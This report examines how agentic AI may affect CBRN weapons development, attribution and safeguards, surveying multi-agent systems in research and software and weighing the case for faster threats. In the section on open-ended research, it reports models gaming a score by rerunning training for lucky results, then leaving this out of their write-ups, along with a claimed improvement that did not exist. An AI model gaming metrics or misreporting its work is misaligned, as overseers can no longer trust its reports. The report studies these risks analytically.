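# Agentic AI and CBRN Threats: Faster Development, Harder Attribution and Strained Safeguards

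## What agentic AI, CBRN threats and attribution mean

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that carries out work over many steps. A person gives the system a goal, and the system plans how to reach it, uses software tools and acts on the results, sometimes for days and with little human direction. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the classes of weapon able to cause mass casualties. An AI system that does part of the work itself, rather than only answering questions, might help someone trying to build a weapon get further or progress faster. It might also make attribution, which means identifying who was responsible, harder for investigators. Safeguards that AI companies designed for conversations between one person and one model might catch less when many agents share a task.

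Specialists disagree about how agentic AI affects CBRN weapons development, attribution and safeguards, and some of the disagreement is about terms. "Agentic" has no settled meaning, "CBRN" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which have little in common, and people who argue over "attribution" often mean different things by it.

### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program called a harness, which connects the model to tools, keeps a memory of what has happened and runs the model repeatedly until the task is done. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Because every action passes through the harness, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026),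 a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, treats it as a natural place to log and restrict what an agent does.

Preparing a literature review is a good harmless example. It involves finding the published research on a question, deciding by explicit rules which studies to include, and writing up their findings. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe a system of agents that does this. In October 2026 they used it to review research on how AI chatbots affect university students' learning.

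The researcher supplied the goal. To plan the search, one agent split the goal into eight concepts, with synonyms and terms to exclude for each, and another turned these into database queries. Sending a query is a tool call. The model writes a structured request, the harness passes it to the database, and the reply, called the result, is added to the text the model reads next. The result may be an error. In this run, one database rejected every query, so the search continued on three others.

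The first pass produced 79 studies. A quality-checking agent reported that only one of them dated from before 2023 and that none covered older, rule-based chatbots. The researcher chose to improve the collection. The agent in charge of updates could search only for newer papers, so the coordinating agent had other agents trace ten further works through citations and search again for the years 2018 to 2022. The final collection held 100 studies, 19 of them from before 2023.

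A chatbot asked the same question gives a summary or some advice on how to search. The person still has to search, sift the results and change approach if the first attempt goes poorly.

An agent works in a loop, building on its own earlier results, so an early error can distort everything that follows. Its steps are also hard to predict because language models are not deterministic, a point stressed in a 2025 essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An agent given the same goal twice may take different actions.

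### Coordinators, specialists and reviewers

Cruz and colleagues built a multi-agent system for the review, in which several agents divide the task and pass results to one another. A conductor agent runs fifteen specialists, under instructions whose first rule is "You orchestrate, you don't execute". One specialist defines the scope, another searches for papers, and a curator scores each paper from 0 to 10 for relevance. Others analyse the collection and draw the figures, a synthesizer writes the draft, and a reviewer checks it. The conductor gives each specialist its own instructions, the research goal and the output of the earlier steps, then checks that the expected file exists before moving on. The agents communicate only through files in a shared folder.

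*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the same job more coarsely, among a lead agent and four specialists. The researcher must confirm the criteria before the agents apply them. If the researcher later changes a criterion, the system marks everything that depends on it as out of date.

Dividing the work among specialist agents helps because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and each specialist starts with most of that space free. Specialists can also work in parallel. In the research system that Anthropic described, a lead agent writes a plan, creates several subagents to research different parts of the question at the same time, and uses their findings to decide whether to create more. A separate agent then matches the claims in the finished text to their sources.

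Besides systems with a coordinator at the top, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes pairs in which one agent produces work and another checks it, teams of long-lived agents that take tasks from a queue, agents that react to one another's messages through a router, and agents that read and write a shared store with none in charge. Each arrangement has its own weakness. Details often disappear when findings pass through a coordinator several times. When agents trigger one another by message, reconstructing what happened takes careful logging. When they use a shared store, there may be no agent that had the whole plan, which makes it harder to find out later how a decision was made.

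Reviewer agents are less trustworthy than their name suggests. Anthropic warns that a verifier without precise criteria will approve whatever it receives. In the chatbot review, the reviewer agent caught fourteen minor problems, including a wrong statement about how many studies in one section had used language models, but it missed that the figures showed the wrong numbers. In a second run, on a different topic, it missed that the curator's log listed 133 scored records while the dataset that later agents used held 131. The reviewer was also a model of the same family as the agents whose work it judged.

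The researcher exercised less oversight than the design implied. Cruz and colleagues built the system to stop at three points for a researcher's decision on borderline papers, the adequacy of the collection and the outline. For the first 48 borderline papers, the researcher told the conductor to include those that could be included and exclude the rest. For the next 24, the instruction was "decide yourself". The design assigned these decisions to a person, but in practice a model made them. The Frontier Model Forum warns more generally that people who click through approvals may create only an illusion of oversight.

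### Where definitions of "agentic" differ

The word "agent" is older than language models. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, a survey published by the French data protection authority, lists robotic vacuum cleaners and computer-game characters as earlier examples. Some official definitions still include them. The European Commission's definition requires only that a system take in information from its environment and act in ways that may affect it, while the Spanish data protection authority's definition requires a language model.

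Definitions differ more sharply on whether agentic AI involves more than one agent. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper of February 2026, compares existing definitions. The organisation's companion article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes an AI agent, a system that perceives and acts with some autonomy, from agentic AI, which generally means several coordinated agents that split up a complex goal and pursue it for long periods under minimal supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes much the same distinction, while France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs uses a single definition for both.

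The narrower usage, which reserves "agentic" for teams of agents, fits CBRN risks poorly because one capable agent working alone for a week with good tools raises most of the same questions about speed and blame. It makes more sense to call a system agentic if it contains one or more agents and pursues a goal over many steps with limited human direction, and to keep "multi-agent" for cases where division of labour matters.

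Even then, the boundary is not sharp. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. It increases with the complexity of the goal and the environment, the system's ability to adapt, and how far the system acts without supervision. The literature-review system falls somewhere in the middle, because its designers fixed the order of the steps but let each agent work out how to do its own. Darous, following the French research institute Inria, sets the threshold at acting autonomously rather than merely accessing information. By that standard, a model that sends the email, places the order or runs the program would count as agentic, while one that looks things up before it answers would not.

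Rickli and Knappe add that current agents may choose their own steps, but they work towards broad goals that people set. They describe agentic AI as still a technology of human agency, which people use to delegate tasks. This matters a good deal for responsibility.

### What CBRN covers

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes CBRN risks as broad classes of threat that could harm large numbers of people, and notes that some writers add explosives to make CBRNE. ProtectUK's *What is CBRN Terrorism?*, a British counter-terrorism police guide, uses the term for both actual and threatened use, but excludes actions by states, most of which international conventions prohibit.

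All four classes can cause harm, but they differ in their materials, the skills they require and how they are controlled. Chemical threats range from household and industrial substances to agents that states developed for war. They require skills in chemistry and chemical production, and an international treaty bans the weapons and subjects declared industrial sites to inspection. Biological threats involve living organisms or the toxins they produce. They require life-science skills that depend heavily on laboratory practice, and much of the equipment and knowledge is also used in ordinary medicine. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate of its own. Radiological and nuclear threats both involve radioactivity. The reference site CIPedia uses "nuclear" for nuclear fuel and chain reactions and "radiological" for every other radioactive substance. Hospitals and industry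 use radiological sources under licence. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, and the plant that produces it is so large and so closely watched that states have kept a near-monopoly.

The single label "CBRN" survives partly because regulators and companies find it convenient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, lists CBRN as one category of risk. But in 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put nuclear and radiological capabilities in a research category, for dangers that might become severe but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The European Commission, in a statement that ASIS International reproduced, referred to AI lowering barriers to chemical or biological weapons but did not mention radiological or nuclear ones. A finding about agents and biology is therefore not a finding about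 CBRN as a whole, because an agent that speeds up biological research does not supply the fissile material needed for a nuclear weapon.

Broadly, any weapons effort needs knowledge, materials, production and a means of delivery. An agent can work directly on whatever a computer can reach, which includes much of the knowledge and some of the planning. For the rest, it must act through people or automated equipment. Agents could carry out the literature review from the first query to the finished manuscript because it involves only text, so that example doesn't show whether they could complete work that requires a laboratory.

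### Uplift, barriers and ceilings

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources available to them, so it depends on what those resources are. Cruz and colleagues cite a study of 195 conventional reviews, which took an average of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication. Their own chatbot review ran from 14 to 26 October. On those figures the agents look nearly forty times faster. But the 67.3 weeks include peer review and editorial decisions, while only another agent had reviewed the agents' manuscript. Experienced teams with older software had already completed whole reviews in two weeks. Compared with those teams, the agents saved almost no calendar time, though they may still have saved a lot of human labour.

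Claims about weapons need the same care. A chatbot that answers a question correctly provides no uplift if the user would have found the answer in a library. An agent that finishes a task the user could never have done provides a great deal of uplift, unless something else was holding the user back, in which case it provides rather little.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes the danger of uplift to beginners from the danger of uplift to experts. The barrier to entry is the skill, time and money someone needs to use an existing capability. If AI lowers it, more people can do what specialists do now, even if the science doesn't advance. The ceiling of harm is the worst outcome that the most capable actors could cause, and AI raises it only by enabling something that even experts could not do before. In the literature-review case, AI lowers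 the barrier when it helps a first-year student produce a competent review, and it raises the ceiling when a veteran team uses agents to find a pattern no human reader could have found.

The Forum is concerned about agents that operate biological tools, which are specialised software, often AI models trained on biological data, for analysing or designing biological material. Using these tools usually requires expertise in both biology and computing. An agent that picks the tool, prepares the input and interprets the output could reduce the expertise needed, and one that combines several tools in new ways might extend what even experts can do. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the other. For example, a trial in which novices do better with an agent shows little about what a state laboratory could achieve with it.

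Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report's finding that general-purpose AI can reduce barriers to developing such weapons by producing laboratory instructions and helping to troubleshoot procedures. According to the summary, the report also found substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk, because producing the weapons remains difficult in practice.

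Part of that difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. An experienced experimenter may sense that a procedure is going wrong well before being able to explain why. If most would-be attackers fail because they lack this skill, even much better instructions may help them only a little. The obstacle shrinks if an agent can watch, correct and adapt, or if automated equipment does the manual work. Much of the argument about agents and biological weapons is about whether tacit knowledge will keep holding attackers back or whether agents and automation can make up for it.

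Dual use complicates every remedy. A capability is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Chin gives the example of a model with biological capabilities, which can assist medical research or a weapons maker. Agents make the problem harder because planning, searching and coordinating are useful for nearly everything. Nobody could ban these skills, which were also used to produce a review of educational chatbots.

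### Three questions inside "attribution"

The Frontier Model Forum warns that expert actors may be particularly interested in agents that reduce the chances of attribution. Attribution covers a technical question about an account, a factual question about a weapon and a legal question about responsibility. An attacker might obscure the answer to one of these and leave the others clear.

Agent tracing means linking an agent's observed actions to an account and to the operator behind it, the person or organisation that set the agent running. The evidence is digital, and the most useful part is often held by the model provider, the company that hosts the model and keeps logs of its use. A website that the agent visits has much less of it. In the chatbot review, the researcher declined to give a contact address, so the databases received the agents' queries without one, but the company hosting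 the model could still have connected the work to an account. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, there may be no such company to ask. Even when investigators can trace an account, it may not identify the operator, because people share accounts and thieves steal them.

Forensic attribution uses physical, biological and intelligence evidence to determine who made or used a weapon. Agent logs may help, but they are not enough on their own. They can show that someone used an account to ask an agent suspicious questions without establishing whether that person ever made anything. Investigators might also identify an attacker from materials, witnesses and travel records and never learn that an agent had been involved.

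The culprit is the most obvious party to hold legally responsible, but others may also have had duties. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among the model's developers, the companies that deploy the agent, tool suppliers, the services the agent visits and its users. Darous expects responsibility to become harder to divide as agents act across many services at once. Chin notes that in systems of many agents, harm may arise from their interaction rather than from any single agent.

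That last problem matters to engineers but may matter less to a court. Suppose the chatbot review wrongly left out an important study. The curator scored the papers, then the conductor decided the borderline cases and departed from the curator's advice in twelve of the first 48. Finding which agent made the mistake could require a search through the files, but the people who put their names to the published review are responsible for it either way. In a weapons case, nobody would have signed the work, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the operator knew and intended. If the operator worked for a government, the question would move from the criminal courts to the law of treaties and state responsibility, under which the country would be held to account.

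## What multi-agent systems already do in research, software and industry

AI agents now do work in mathematics, data analysis and software that would take skilled people months, and at least once they have solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. They have also failed at ordinary research projects, and hid the failure in some of their write-ups. Whether agents could speed up a weapons effort depends partly on the kind of work it involves, and their record in legitimate fields gives some idea of where they are reliable.

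### A proof from 10,000 agents

In September 2026 a team of OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In a breakdown, the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had not known for about 90 years whether this could happen, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The agents' example starts with fluid at rest and applies a smooth outside force, which the institute's official problem statement allows.

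OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents used an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, nobody knew whether smooth flows always stay smooth, so staff asked some groups to prove that they do and others to prove that they can break down.

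The staff had also set some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down even without an outside force. This result led the staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution to work from. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents that had received this guidance reached the proof about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took a further 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

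The agents found the mathematics, while people chose the problems, saw that the Euler result mattered, and decided what the agents should work on next. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous and also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions are fair.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, Navier–Stokes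 alone would cost about $6.5 million, a large expense for a university department but a very small one for a government.

Credit for the result is disputed. Rumours about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic prompted the effort. The pair had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute leaves some doubt about how much of the idea came from the agents, but not about whether the proof is correct, because a computer has checked it.

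Mathematics suits large teams of agents unusually well because software such as Lean can check proofs automatically, and few other fields have a comparable tool. Thousands of failed attempts use up only computing time, and one proof that passes the check is enough.

### AI scientists

In the natural sciences, the nearest equivalent is the "AI scientist", a system that reads the literature, proposes hypotheses and analyses data. A well-documented example is Kosmos, built by the company Edison Scientific (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). A scientist gives Kosmos an objective and a dataset, and it works in cycles. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks, in which agents either search the literature or write code to analyse the data. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. After at most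 12 hours it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code.

In one test, Kosmos analyzed measurements of brain chemicals from an unpublished study of how cooling protects the brains of mice. It reached the same main conclusion as the researchers about which chemical process had changed, and nine of its top fifteen chemicals matched theirs. It also ruled out a rival explanation, but the data could not support that step because they recorded how much of each chemical was present, not how fast it was being made.

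That mistake fits a wider pattern. Outside experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined the two. The sample is small (the percentages imply that 11 of 19 combined statements were correct), but the gap is large. The combined statements also contain the interpretation, which is the part of a scientific report that readers most want to rely on. Someone who used a Kosmos report without checking it would be acting on a fair number of errors and would have no easy way to identify them.

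Claims about how much time the system saves also need care. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did the equivalent of 6.14 months of their own research. Mitchener and colleagues separately estimated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a human scientist would have read all 1,500 papers in full, when a good one would have skipped most of them. The returns also seem to diminish, since going from five cycles to twenty only about doubled the research time that the scientists thought they had saved.

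The developers count seven discoveries, three that reproduced findings Kosmos had not seen and four that added something new to the literature. Experts in the field corroborated each one with their own analysis. People set the question, supplied the data and checked the answer, and the agents did the work in between.

### From a design to the laboratory

Kosmos starts work after an experiment is over, while the Virtual Lab, another multi-agent system, worked on the stage before the experiment. It designed nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, intended to attach to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes one agent acting as principal investigator, others as specialists in fields such as immunology and machine learning, and another as a critic that looked for errors.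 The agents combined existing software tools into a workflow, used it to modify known nanobodies, and ranked the results to produce 92 designs for laboratory testing.

The tests showed that a couple of the designs could now attach to a recent variant. This is useful, but attaching to a virus is an early step towards a treatment. The same account's conclusion that such systems can "autonomously generate and validate" therapeutic molecules goes too far, because the agents generated the designs but physical experiments validated them.

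*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quotes the report's finding that some agents can now run biological software and operate laboratory equipment directly. The report adds that several research groups have agents for "end-to-end workflows". It lists literature review, hypothesis generation, experimental design and data analysis, but not carrying out the experiment. The blogger takes the report's warnings seriously but is sceptical about AI "co-scientists".

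*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that the gap exists because agents are increasingly good at long plans and at working with robots or software, but still struggle with hands-on laboratory skills, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. On this view, an automated laboratory helps most when the procedure is already settled and the instruments return clear readings. The paper does not measure this, and tests on biological tasks provide more direct evidence for or against it than the Virtual Lab does.

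### Research that nobody can check automatically

Much research has no proof checker and no ready-made dataset. The researcher has to decide what would count as evidence and notice when an approach is going nowhere. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do this. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, whose answers were not online, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. In each run, a lead agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 could create subagents and had six days, $3,000 of model use, internet access and rented processors for its experiments.

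The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". But the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Most colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. People stepped in to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft, but they did none of the research.

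Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for something less ambitious. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but chose one after five hours. An AI reviewer supplied by the researchers rejected the drafts in every round of revision. The experiments needed to be redesigned, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

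Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw much the same failures, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The study covers only two papers. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the submissions. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. These points limit how far the result applies to other research, but they don't make the rejections look unfair, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

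Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a second test, which scored results numerically instead of using reviewers. The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a better way of training language models, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training. When Epoch compared the two at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model reported one.

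Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its score could understate what an unrestricted version would do. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% is the better guide to what agents could do at the time.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, which makes a useless method look better than it is. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups presented the methods as newer than they were. A person had to check everything before Epoch could tell how little the models had achieved.

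The agents in the first study behaved better than Epoch's. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because Epoch's agents had a score to raise, while those in the first study only had to satisfy a reviewer. If so, measurable goals help agents make progress but also give them a target to exploit.

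Newer models did better on Epoch's task, probably because their training data included the paper that described the human method, which makes the improvement less informative. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye infer from this that agents have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out. Agents in the other study completed every engineering step, which seems to conflict with that conclusion, but running an experiment without errors is probably a much easier skill than getting a new method to work.

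### Software and office work

Agents have the longest record in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that this time rose from about 4 minutes in 2023 to 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026. Stronger models have come out since. A 50% success rate is often good enough in programming, because a failed attempt usually shows up in testing and the agent can try again.

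Agents can also complete whole projects. Before their study of research, Kirgis and colleagues gave an older Claude model a similar setup and asked it to make an iPhone app, which it built and released on its own. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model called Luna from a rather vague instruction. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI advertised this as saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the episode does not appear in the company's 81-page system card, which contains technical and safety documentation. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the work people did.

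Office work is harder to test automatically, and agents do less well at it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of people. The trial covered six models and 11 tasks. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) concluded that AI could "not yet" do the organisation's work. Epoch then tested the next releases, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that they also fell short of the standard for an employee. An agent that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still save a colleague a lot of time, but that is a weaker basis for leaving it to work alone.

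Companies are still adding agents to their products. In August 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. The figure is a forecast, though people often quote it as if it described the present, and Gartner gives it as "up to 40%" later in the same press release. It measures how many applications include an agent, not how many customers use one or how well it works. Some of the products may not contain agents at all, since Gartner also complains of "agentwashing", the habit of calling an ordinary AI assistant an agent.

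The forecast covers, for example, a security agent that watches a company's network traffic and user behaviour, assesses a possible attack and starts the response. Gartner expected only a third of agentic systems to combine agents with different skills by 2027, which would leave most businesses with agents that work alone on narrow jobs.

### What dividing the work adds and what it costs

A team's clearest advantage is that it can try many things at once. OpenAI could pursue a proof and a disproof of the same statement without guessing which was true. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked about a century in total. Specialised roles are a smaller advantage. A literature agent in Kosmos does not have to keep thousands of lines of analysis code in its limited working text, and the critic in the Virtual Lab examined designs it had not helped produce.

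Agents can also catch one another's mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The lead agent caught all five, and none reached the final papers. But the researchers had specifically told it to check its subagents' work, and false results are fairly easy to find when the data are at hand. The reviewing agents in the same study also recognised that the papers were weak, but the papers stayed weak because nothing in the system turned that criticism into better ideas.

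Without checks, errors build up quickly. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37%. Errors do less harm in real projects than this calculation suggests, because many don't matter and some are easy to notice when they crash the program. The dangerous errors look like valid results, so later agents build on them as established. Similarly, a Kosmos report can join two sound findings with an unsound inference.

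Agents also lose track of their instructions on long projects. When an agent's working text grows too long, the harness summarizes the earlier part, and the summary can leave out instructions. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents acknowledged rules on how long to explore and how long the paper could be, then later broke them. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. One agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files. An operator relying on agents to keep a secret over several days would have reason to worry about such lapses.

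Designers have found partial remedies. Kosmos keeps its shared record outside any single agent, and Mitchener and colleagues credit this with keeping about 200 agent runs on one objective. OpenAI's staff had Codex gather the groups' best ideas, then passed them on. A lead agent can also give a problem to a new subagent that has no record of the failed approaches. The agents in the two rejected projects routinely used subagents for other tasks, but rarely to start again.

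It is harder to tell how much of the success came from teamwork. OpenAI used a new, stronger model, a very large budget and thousands of agents, and it reported no comparison with the same model and budget in a simpler arrangement. The Euler result took about 100 agents and roughly two days, which suggests that much of the success came from the model. More agents allow more attempts, which help most when an easy, reliable test can identify the one that worked.

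## The case that agents will speed up CBRN threat development

People who expect agents to speed up weapons development argue that a shortage of skill and sustained effort holds back many would-be attackers, and that agents are making both easier to obtain. They don't usually claim that an agent will build a weapon by itself. Almost all of them have biological weapons in mind. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools contains most of the argument.

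1. Many people who might want such a weapon lack the expertise to make one, and this stops a good number of them.
2. Agents supply expertise on demand and carry out some of the steps themselves.
3. Agents can choose, run and combine specialised tools that would otherwise need a trained user.
4. Agents take over much of the burden of managing a long project.
5. So more people can attempt more, and experts can explore more in the same time.

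The argument concludes that agents will lead to more attempts to develop CBRN weapons. More attempts will lead to more weapons only if no other obstacle stops all the extra attempts. Critics reply that a lack of materials and hands-on skill will stop all of them. Supporters can accept that these obstacles stop most newcomers, because a small chance of success adds up over many attempts.

Suppose that ten groups try to make a weapon, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If agents draw in another 90 less able groups, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success rises to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can expect nearly all novices to fail and still worry about having many more of them, unless the newcomers' chance of success is practically zero.

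### How well each premise stands

Few people dispute that weapons work takes expertise, even the part done on a computer. It is harder to show that a lack of expertise is what stops people, because someone without training may also lack money, a laboratory and accomplices, and hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder. If groups with trained scientists had failed about as often as groups without them, expertise would be a weak barrier, and making it easier to obtain would change little.

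Agents clearly supply written expertise and carry out steps on a computer. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is evidence for the expertise, and agents' record in software and machine learning is evidence for the computer work. It is still a forecast that these abilities would give real uplift to a weapons effort. The forecast would be false if novices using current agents did no better on realistic tasks than novices using a search engine.

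Researchers have run tests along these lines, but the results go out of date quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 roundtable of more than 50 experts. The federation held it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and helped fund the report. One participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. A poor result from an old model is therefore weak evidence against the premise. But if supporters could answer every such result by pointing to the next model, nothing would count against their forecast, so a fair version of it would name a task and a date.

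The Frontier Model Forum says agents can already handle "initial tool-selection and tool-operation tasks", based on a single RAND Corporation assessment from June 2026. It forecasts only that agents "may be able to" coordinate several advanced tools across a whole project "in the near future". The forecast would fail if agents, when passing results between tools, kept making mistakes that only a specialist could spot, because the user would then still need the specialist. The AI scientist Kosmos had a similar weakness when it combined findings from data and literature.

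The premise that agents could help manage a project deserves more attention than it gets. A project can fail because it is badly organised, even when the science is achievable, and an agent that assigns tasks and revises the plan after a setback might keep it going. The Forum suggests that this could make a biological threat easier to carry out in practice, even if it "does not fundamentally change the underlying scientific challenge". Its only citation here is a January 2024 RAND red-team study, in which people play the part of attackers. The study is too old to be much evidence about agents that can work for days.

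Better evidence comes from legitimate research, where agents have kept projects running for days, though they sometimes failed to follow instructions. The premise is therefore already largely true for work done entirely on a computer, but it is still a forecast for work that depends on people, deliveries and equipment. That forecast would be wrong if agents needed so much supervision that their operators saved no effort.

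### Two conclusions from one argument

The argument concludes that agents would both lower the barrier to entry and raise the ceiling of harm. They could lower the barrier just by making existing capabilities easier to use, but to raise the ceiling they would have to help experts do something new. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they might find patterns in biological data that people miss, reduce trial and error, or combine tools into designs that no single tool could produce, though it describes each as something AI "could" or "may" do.

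Experts at the roundtable drew a similar distinction, which the Federation of American Scientists labels "risk from diffusion" and "risk from amplification". Several linked diffusion to general-purpose language models, which spread knowledge to more people. Others focused on specialised design tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do. An agent can combine the two risks, because a general-purpose model can operate the specialised tool for its user. This is the best reason to treat agents as a separate concern, since someone who tests the model or the tool alone could find it fairly harmless and miss what the two can do together.

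There is some evidence that AI can expand what biologists are able to create. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, the first time anyone had used the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. But the designers were experts, and they used a specialised model rather than the kind of language model that drives agents. Their result therefore doesn't show how much an agent would have added, or whether a beginner with an agent could have done the same.

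### Non-experts

The Frontier Model Forum considers three kinds of actor: non-experts, experts, and agents that act with little human involvement. The argument differs a good deal between them.

Non-experts are limited mainly by their lack of expertise, so they stand to gain the most from a system that supplies it. The Forum expects agents to help them with tasks that used to take substantial training, time or institutional support, and perhaps to help them adapt tools for their own narrow purposes. If this is right, agents will mainly increase the number of people who can make a serious attempt.

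Reliability is the weak point in the case that agents will help non-experts. An expert has a fair chance of noticing when an agent is wrong, while a novice mostly has to trust it. An agent that is right four times out of five could therefore greatly help a professional but lead a beginner into a dead end. A novice could ask a second agent to check the first one's work, but reviewing agents have been unreliable in legitimate research too. The case for non-experts therefore depends on agents becoming more reliable as well as more knowledgeable. That seems likely given recent progress, but it is a separate forecast that supporters seldom state.

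### Experts and states

State weapons programmes already have expertise, so the argument that agents would speed up their work has to rest on time, staff and the range of things they can try. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some roundtable participants thought AI could "compress iteration cycles" by helping researchers choose designs, decide which experiments to run first and fix errors sooner. A team that completes each cycle in half the time can explore twice as many ideas in a year.

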